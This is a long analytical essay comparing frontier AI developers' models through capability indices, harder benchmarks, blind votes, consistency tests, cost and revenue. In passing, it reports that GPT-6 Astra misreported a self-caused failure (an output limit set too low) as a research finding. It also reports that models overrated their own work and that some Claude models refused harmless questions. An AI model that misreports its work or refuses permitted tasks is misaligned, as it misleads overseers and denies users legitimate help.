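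A gap in points can also change suddenly. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Chinese companies had released only smaller models in the previous two months. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which widened the gap in points at once, while the lag on the Progress Index grew by only a day at a time.

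How fast the frontier moves also affects how to read claims that open-weight models are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

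This result rests on only three eras and depends on which models and tests represent each one. A shorter catch-up time also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in scores. If the lag falls from 10 months to 4.3 while the frontier speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the follower is still about 5 points behind. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

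### Keeping pace without taking the lead

A steady lag could mean that a large advantage in compute gives a lead of only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5 and little more than a hundredth of the one for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher.

Chinese developers have also overtaken some of the biggest spenders. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, higher than the best scores at the time from Google (154.6), Meta (154.3) and SpaceXAI (153.9), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it came out in October. Willison notes that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58.

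But no Chinese model has ever led the ECI, and all 17 models that led it between GPT-4 and June 2026 were American. If a Chinese developer had had a one in five chance of taking the lead each time, the chance of none ever doing so would be about 2 percent. That figure is rough because the outcomes aren't independent, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

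If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten and a half months behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only 2.4 to 4.7 times. Followers with a tenth of the chips and that shorter lag would therefore have to be making up a factor of two to four in other ways, such as copying, distillation and methods of their own. Those gains would be large, but not enough to put them ahead.

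It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing, because the trend depends heavily on the starting date and the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and then fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest just a month after that peak, when DeepSeek released R1. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

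Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has been more pessimistic than many outside observers. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI quoted him as saying the truth may be that the gap between American and Chinese AI "is actually widening." Ho thought the compute gap had not changed much so far, but might grow as American companies finished data centers costing tens of billions of dollars each. Even then, the lag could grow gradually. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a developer that drops from a tenth of the leader's effective compute to a twentieth falls only about three months further behind.

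## Whether the gap between leading models is shrinking

Developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed several months behind, but the leaders seem to be getting closer to each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, makes the strongest version of this claim. It says capability is "no longer a clear differentiator" between top models, so companies increasingly have to compete on cost, reliability and usefulness.

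The main evidence comes from Arena, a website that turns people's votes between pairs of answers into chess-style ratings. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322 and Google's 1,117. In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the top four models were within about 97 points of each other. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 22 points of each other. Alibaba's best model was rated 1,449, DeepSeek's 1,424 and Meta's 1,335.

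If two ratings differ by d points, voters should prefer the higher-rated model with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). OpenAI's lead over Google in 2023 corresponds to winning 76 percent of the votes, a 97-point lead to 64 percent, and a 22-point lead to 53 percent.

However, votes are a weak test of capability. Many people ask everyday questions that every leading model can answer, so they may choose the answer with the nicer tone. The AI Index uses ratings that Arena adjusts for style, but no adjustment can show which model is more capable when the question is easy enough for both. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their ratings by privately testing several versions of a model or by training on data from Arena.

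Arena's ranking also differs from the ECI's on which companies belong in the leading group. Arena ranked xAI above OpenAI in March. On the ECI, no xAI model released by mid-June scored above 148.9, almost ten points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored in March. That gap equals about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

The AI Index has some evidence that doesn't depend on votes. On tests of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, the gap between the first and fifteenth models was as small as three percentage points. Scores ranged from 60 to 90 percent, so the 100 percent ceiling can't fully explain the small gaps.

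### Comparing models that took different tests

A combined index tries to get around saturation by linking old tests to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They adapted it from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

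C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. For a single test result p, the formula can be turned around:

C = D + ln(p/(1−p)) / α

Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and scored 70 percent. Another has taken only ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, and scored 80 percent. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The first model's capability is 145.4 + 0.85/0.08, or 156, and the second's is 145.4 + 1.39/0.21, or 152. The first model has the higher capability despite its lower test score because scores on WeirdML rise more slowly with capability.

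Epoch AI estimates the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, linking the tests through models that have scores on more than one. In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, Llama 2 70B scored 70 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and GPT-5 scored 91 percent on a mock version of AIME, a high-school math competition. Neither model has a score on the other's test, but GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on the mock AIME. The competition problems are evidently much harder, and the index puts Llama 2 70B at 117, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

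The index can also distinguish models that score about the same on an old test. GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored within a point of each other on GSM8K but are six points apart on the ECI.

Some of the links between benchmarks rest on few results. Only five models in those data were tested on both math benchmarks, and all five scored above 80 percent on the easier one and below 10 percent on the harder one. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help connect the two. Epoch AI had 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

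### When the hard tests run out

The index can measure a lead at the frontier only if some of its tests are still hard for the best models. In Epoch AI's model, the noise in a score is 2σ√(p(1−p)), where σ is the noise at a score of 50 percent. A small gain in capability raises the expected score by αp(1−p) per point. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the approximate error in a capability estimate based on one test:

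error in C ≈ 2σ / (α√(p(1−p)))

With a slope of 0.21 and a σ of 0.1, the error is 1.9 ECI points for a model that scores 50 percent, 3.2 points at 90 percent and 6.8 points at 98 percent. At 99.9 percent the error is about 30 points, so the score is evidence of almost nothing except that the model is very good at that test.

Near-perfect scores are now common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) looked at four leading models in August and found that the models' developers no longer reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500.

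The formula would give a model with a perfect score infinite capability, so Epoch AI treats 100 percent as 99.9 percent. On a test with a slope of 0.21, that puts the model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while using 99 percent would put it 22 points above. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticizes the index for depending on this choice.

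Epoch AI reduces this problem by scoring a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10 and 90 percent. But a model with almost perfect results on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI score until someone tested it on harder ones.

The published ranges show how uncertain the scores are. In June 2026, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first by one point, but the 90 percent range for its score ran from 156 to 169, equal to about 11 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. In another version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points.

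Overlapping ranges can make a comparison look less certain than it is, though, because much of the error is shared. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch AI estimates, every model tested on it should have a higher score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that compares two models directly. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), this method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

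Astra scored only about three points higher than Fable 5.1. If each score had a range as wide as Fable 5's and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 70 percent chance that Astra is better. A small gap can therefore be real even when the ranges overlap a lot. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is much less certain, and the two were tied in October.

### When strengths and weaknesses cancel out

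Two models with similar scores on a general index can still differ in individual subjects. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and was ahead in math, but it trailed by three points in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts subject scores on the same scale as general scores, so Astra's 170 in math means its math results were what would be expected from a model with a general score of 170.

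Subject scores also depend on having enough hard tests. Epoch AI gives a model a subject score only if the model scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in that subject. Astra already exceeds the upper limit on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest math tests available, with a score of 98 percent.

Companies often have different strengths. Amin compared coding and science scores for 34 models released up to March 2026 and used the overall trend to predict each model's science score from its coding score. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher in science than predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Models from the same company varied a lot, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below its prediction, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored about three points above. Most of the scores come from the models' own developers.

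Using several numbers instead of one would show more of this, but it requires more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in 2026, divides ability into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done with tools, and older question-answering tests. It predicted results left out of the fitting data much better than a single index did. Part of that advantage probably comes from including humans in the data, since people find many of the puzzles easy and the science questions hard.

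Only 6 percent of the possible results were available, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as expecting each new model in a family to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed some older models and the human groups differently. No frontier model had results on the eight tests that best define the question-answering category, so the estimates for frontier models in that category come mostly from the assumptions.

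### Do harder tests reopen the gap?

If saturation is hiding a lead, the same models should be further apart on a harder test. The next table compares three pairs of models. The first row uses OpenAI's launch figures, as compiled by the AI company Vellum. The second uses the physics tests that Ansari and colleagues cleaned up, and the third uses scores collected by Agarwal and Jain. Inkling is an American open-weight model, and Sarvam-105B is an Indian one.

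| Models | Easier test | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Harder test | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | BrowseComp (91.5 and 90.4) | 1.1 | 0.13 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.7 and 37.3) | 20.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | PHYBench (90.2 and 87.6) | 2.6 | 0.26 | CritPt (87.5 and 78.2) | 9.3 | 0.67 |
| Inkling and Sarvam-105B | GPQA Diamond (87.2 and 78.7) | 8.5 | 0.61 | Humanity's Last Exam (46.0 and 11.2) | 34.8 | 1.91 |

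All three gaps are much larger on the harder test. They are also larger in log-odds, so scores bunching up near 100 percent don't fully explain the difference. Faulty questions may be limiting the stronger model's score on the easier test. The tests may also measure different skills. This is very likely in the first row, since BrowseComp tests finding information on the web and Terminal-Bench tests working in the command line. The physics comparison is better because both tests cover the same subject.

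But only the physics comparison involves two leading rivals. The first row compares an OpenAI model with its predecessor, and neither model in the third row is at the frontier. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 is a better test of convergence because they came out about a day apart. They scored 57.7 and 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap of less than two points, even though tests separate models best near the middle of the range.

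Results from the Artificial Analysis index suggest that harder tests can close a gap between models. According to Vellum's figures, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points when Astra came out. The two were tied after Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, so the earlier lead came partly from the choice of tests.

Some new tests don't separate different companies' models very much either. On a test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 69 percent, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 67 percent, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 62 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 60 percent. The range was only nine points, even though all four models had plenty of room to improve. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored higher than Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

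The way a test is run can also matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 asks models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The best score that Agarwal and Jain found in August was 30.2 percent, from Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Astra therefore leads Opus 5 by 32.5 or 69.7 points, depending on the setup, and these results don't show how much Opus 5 would have gained from a similar change.

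### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

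At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader has a time horizon 56 percent as long (2^(−3/3.6)). When the leader can handle a one-hour task, the follower can handle one of about 34 minutes, and when the leader reaches 27 hours, the follower reaches about 15. The difference grows from less than half an hour to almost 12 hours, even though the lag is still three months.

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. A 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days, so timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A test that every model fails can't show which one is ahead, so we know much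 less about the gap on open-ended work than on coding and math.

### How much of the narrowing is real

The ECI still shows the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google getting closer. By Epoch AI's scores, the gap between first and third was about nine points at the end of 2023, ten at the end of 2024 and four at the end of 2025. It was six in June 2026 and, by Mantell and Stewart's figures, three in October.

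Comparing gaps from different years assumes that a point means the same thing at both ends of the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Catch-up times avoid most of this problem because they depend only on which model scores higher. The next table shows how long each rival took to match four important OpenAI models on the ECI, counting differences of up to 0.3 points as a match.

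| OpenAI model | Released | Anthropic's catch-up time | Google's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11.6 months | 14.4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 5.1 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 months | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |

Both rivals now catch up much faster than they did with GPT-4. Most of the improvement came before 2026, and Google took longer to match GPT-5.5 Pro than to match GPT-5. The first row is approximate because the scores for early models are quite uncertain, but a small error in those scores could not explain a whole year.

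The gap hasn't narrowed for every large developer. SpaceXAI was about seven points behind the leader at the end of 2025 and 12 points behind in June 2026, despite xAI's high rating on Arena. Meta's gap shrank from 21 points to seven.

The gap at the top can also reopen suddenly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on November 9, five points above the previous record, although GPT-6.2 Astra roughly caught up within two weeks. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If that is right and rivals aren't speeding up as much, the gap could grow again.

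The AI Index is therefore right that the top few companies are closer in general ability than they were in 2023, and saturation can't explain all of the narrowing. But its claim that capability no longer clearly separates them is too strong, because leading models still differ in particular subjects, and a lag of a few months now means a difference of many hours in the length of task a model can finish.

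## What customers can observe

A model that can finish a 27-hour task is more useful than one limited to 15 hours, but few customers assign tasks that long. Most see answers to ordinary questions, drafts that need correcting, a bill and sometimes a long wait. Whether they can tell which model is strongest depends on the work they give the models and how carefully they compare the results.

### Epoch AI's own work

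Epoch AI ran this comparison on the work its staff do every week. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, held in October. According to Mantell and Stewart, it had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects, analyzing data and drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against the requirements they would set for a human employee, and a model's score was the share of requirements it met. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65 percent.

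In November Hong tested their successors and four other models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met the full standard on any task. Two Claude models came closest, analyzing a data center as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

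By the MIT estimate, OpenAI's greater computing power should have given it a lead of about two points, but it trailed by 17.

The gap is less certain than it looks, because an average over so few tasks depends heavily on each one. Scoring 50 points lower on one of 11 tasks lowers a model's average by 4.5 points. Assuming the November round also had 11 tasks, a 17-point gap would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if the task-by-task differences between the two models had a standard deviation below about 25 points (17 × √11 / 2.23). The differences could easily vary more than that across tasks as unlike as graphic design and data analysis.

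Epoch AI is also a single employer with its own house style. In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of that style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean one. A law firm or a hospital would judge work by different standards. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the test leaves out some work that models already do well.

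GDPx, an index of professional tasks run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranks the same two models in the opposite order. Kan and colleagues report scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2. If each of the 206 tasks were graded pass or fail, that would be about 40 passes against 34, a gap that luck could easily produce. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9 percent, which would be about 22 passes, and its gap with Astra is much less likely to be due to luck.

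It is also unclear how much a customer would gain from the difference between 65 and 82 percent. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models under study. An employer would still need someone to catch mistakes like that. A better draft takes less time to fix, but the employer saves the most when the work no longer needs checking, and none of these models had reached that point.

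### Blind votes

Most customers have no list of requirements and just notice which answer they like better. Blind votes measure this preference by having a person ask a question, read two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and pick one. In the comparison that Epoch AI cites, voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

To detect a preference that weak, a customer needs a lot of votes. Let p be the true share of votes for the better model. The number of comparisons needed is

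n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the models are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference.

| Share preferring the better model | Blind comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 56% | 540 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Someone who made ten careful comparisons every working day would need about eleven weeks to reach 540. ECI leaders typically keep first place for about seven weeks, so the result would often be out of date by then. With 20 comparisons, the smaller model would tie or win more than a third of the time. The first row of the table corresponds to the 22-point spread among the top four companies on Arena in March.

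A large website such as Arena can collect enough votes, but voters may reward a pleasant manner more than ability on easy questions. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with but still rank GPT-6.2 Astra first. They think much of the social media praise for rival models reflects how agreeable those models are, since few of the people posting have problems hard enough to reveal the difference in ability.

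A developer that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result can also get an inflated rating through luck alone. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Their ratings would vary with a standard deviation of about six points, so the highest would be about ten points too high on average. That is almost half of the 22-point spread among the four companies.

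More careful human grading has not settled the matter. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people grade ten AI systems' answers to 62 questions on reasoning, math, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. The graders did not know which system had written each answer. They rated from 1 to 5 how closely it matched an expert-approved reference answer, and the researchers converted each rating into a deviation of (5 − rating)/4.

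Eight systems, including ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, deviated by 78 to 81 percent. An equivalence test confirmed that every pair among the eight was within five points. Claude deviated by 47 percent and Gemini by 49 percent, and one of the two came first on 60 of the 62 questions.

An answer can be correct without resembling the reference, as Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge, so resemblance is not a reliable measure of ability. If it were, ChatGPT would be no better than Llama, and most of its math answers would be bad. Gemini deviated from the reference answers by 26 percent on reasoning and 83 percent on professional knowledge, a difference easier to explain by how those answers were written than by what Gemini can do. The study is decent evidence that people can't separate eight of these systems by how well they match a reference answer, but it does little to show that the eight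 are equally capable.

### The same question sixteen times

Averages can also hide how consistently a model gets things right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers had 18 models answer each question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

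The five most consistent models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if all 16 answers to it were right. The last column of this table shows what a model's 16-answer score would be if its errors were spread at random over questions and attempts.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
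| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Every model does better than the figure in the last column because its errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the extreme case, since it got almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. Customers can learn to work around a failure that always happens, but an intermittent one is more troublesome because the model may pass a trial and then fail in use. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall across the 18 models to each kind of failure.

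Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on one try and by 18.7 points over 16 tries. A customer testing single answers would have to mark about 340 from each model to have a good chance of detecting the smaller gap. A company that runs the same simple step thousands of times a day would see the difference in its error reports.

Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, came ninth here, partly because some Claude models refused a few harmless questions. Counting Fable 5.2's refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its score to 76.9 percent and move it up one place. Misread images mattered more, causing 73 percent of wrong answers across all the models. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 28 points on the visual questions but by under six points on reasoning and language, so a customer who works only with text might barely notice the difference.

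These questions are not a fair sample of everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and they allowed no tools. Many of the images came from a Gemini model and another Gemini model did the grading, but OpenAI still took first place. Individual volunteers also made mistakes. They answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models did on one try. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

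### Price, speed and effort

Rankings usually compare each model at its best, which is often slow and expensive. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites Artificial Analysis's measurements of the top-ranked model. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, took more than four minutes to begin its reply, and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. That speed may suit an overnight review of legal documents, but not a conversation.

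Cheaper models can be just as good at a particular job. Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.2 on a set of coding tasks for less money, and Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at coding for roughly half the price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most people won't find Fable 5.2 noticeably better than Opus 5.5, but in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) he recommends Fable for unusually hard, complex or long tasks.

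Whether the stronger model is worth its price depends on what a success is worth. If it costs $13 more per task and succeeds four more times in every hundred, each additional success costs $325. A company would pay that to find a serious software bug, but not to get a better summary of a meeting.

Customers also can't tell from price lists which model is cheaper to use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* mentions two tests with contradictory results on the cost of those models. The cost of a task depends on the shape of the prompt, the effort setting, how much earlier text the system can reuse, and the software that runs the model. A model with a higher price per token can be cheaper if it needs fewer tokens. OpenAI claims this about its newest models on demanding tasks in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI offered the best performance for the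 money on GDPx at nearly every price, and that a small DeepSeek model was ahead only at the lowest prices.

Effort settings can even reverse a ranking. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with more and less reasoning before each answer. The percentages below are again the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Reasoning tokens per answer, low and high |
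|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% | 14 and 204 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% | 787 and 9,852 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% | 73.7% | 125 and 2,951 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% | 252 and 5,162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% | 32 and 6,340 |

Astra is the most consistent of the five models at high effort, and Neon is the most consistent at low effort. Companies count tokens differently, so the last column is only useful for comparing the same model at different effort levels. High effort makes Sonnet 5.5 about twice as consistent, but it barely improves the consistency of Opus 5.5, even though the model does twenty times as much reasoning as at low effort. Two people could therefore try the same two models, disagree about which is better, and both be right about the settings they used.

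Speed is much easier to notice than accuracy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating ordinary computer software and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. A user would need many tasks to detect the seven-point improvement, but would notice on the first day that tasks finished about half an hour sooner.

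Customers can probably see a lead in computing power most clearly in speed and reliability, since a company with spare chips can answer faster and stay online when demand is high. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic lets customers run Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast for double the price. If the whole task sped up by that much, an average task on the Artificial Analysis index would take 18 minutes and cost about $53. The answers would be no better, because the model's weights are the same.

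### What companies hold back

Customers can compare only the models they can use. GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when OpenAI launched it in September. OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of organizations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, and several models have taken first place on that index by less than that. The public order of the top models could therefore differ from the true one just because one company tests for longer before release.

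Labs release other models to the public with some abilities locked. In early September, before Astra's release, OpenAI described it as the first model that could, on its own, find flaws in real software and chain them into an attack. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the advanced version of this skill to selected partners. In November, Anthropic launched two versions of one model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Because of its safeguards, Fable can refuse work that Mythos would do.

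Kan and colleagues warn that such safeguards also lower the overall GDPx scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking without biology, cybersecurity and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), and considers either ranking defensible. The full ranking is more useful to a biologist, because even a capable model is no help if it refuses the request. The second ranking is better for judging which company has built the strongest model.

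Outsiders cannot tell from any of this which company has the better unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models back, and neither regularly publishes scores for models it is still testing.

### Does revenue reveal quality?

Even if individual customers can't judge models well, their combined spending may show which is best. By that measure, Anthropic took the lead in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares run rates, which extend a company's recent revenue over a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, makes the reported figure believable and suggests that growth had slowed sharply by then.

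Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales while OpenAI's models had the highest scores on the ECI, so either the index does not measure something important or customers were choosing models for reasons other than general ability.

Coding probably explains much of it. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to set off a burst of spending. According to Lee's figures, Anthropic still had an edge in software engineering in September. Revenue may therefore be decent evidence that a model does a valuable job well, but weak evidence that it is the strongest in general.

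Even for coding, sales depend on much besides quality. At the same price per token, a model that uses four times as many tokens to solve a problem brings in four times the revenue. Companies that have built their software and habits around one model may stay with it after a better one appears. A chip shortage, like Anthropic's in the spring, instead holds revenue below demand. Revenue can also grow without better models, as more people discover what existing ones can do. In the view of You and Bye, it would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow.

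Ranking models by use instead of money gives yet another order. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI calls this somewhat misleading, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so low prices may matter more there. ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people, but many use it for free and have never tried the model at the top of the rankings.
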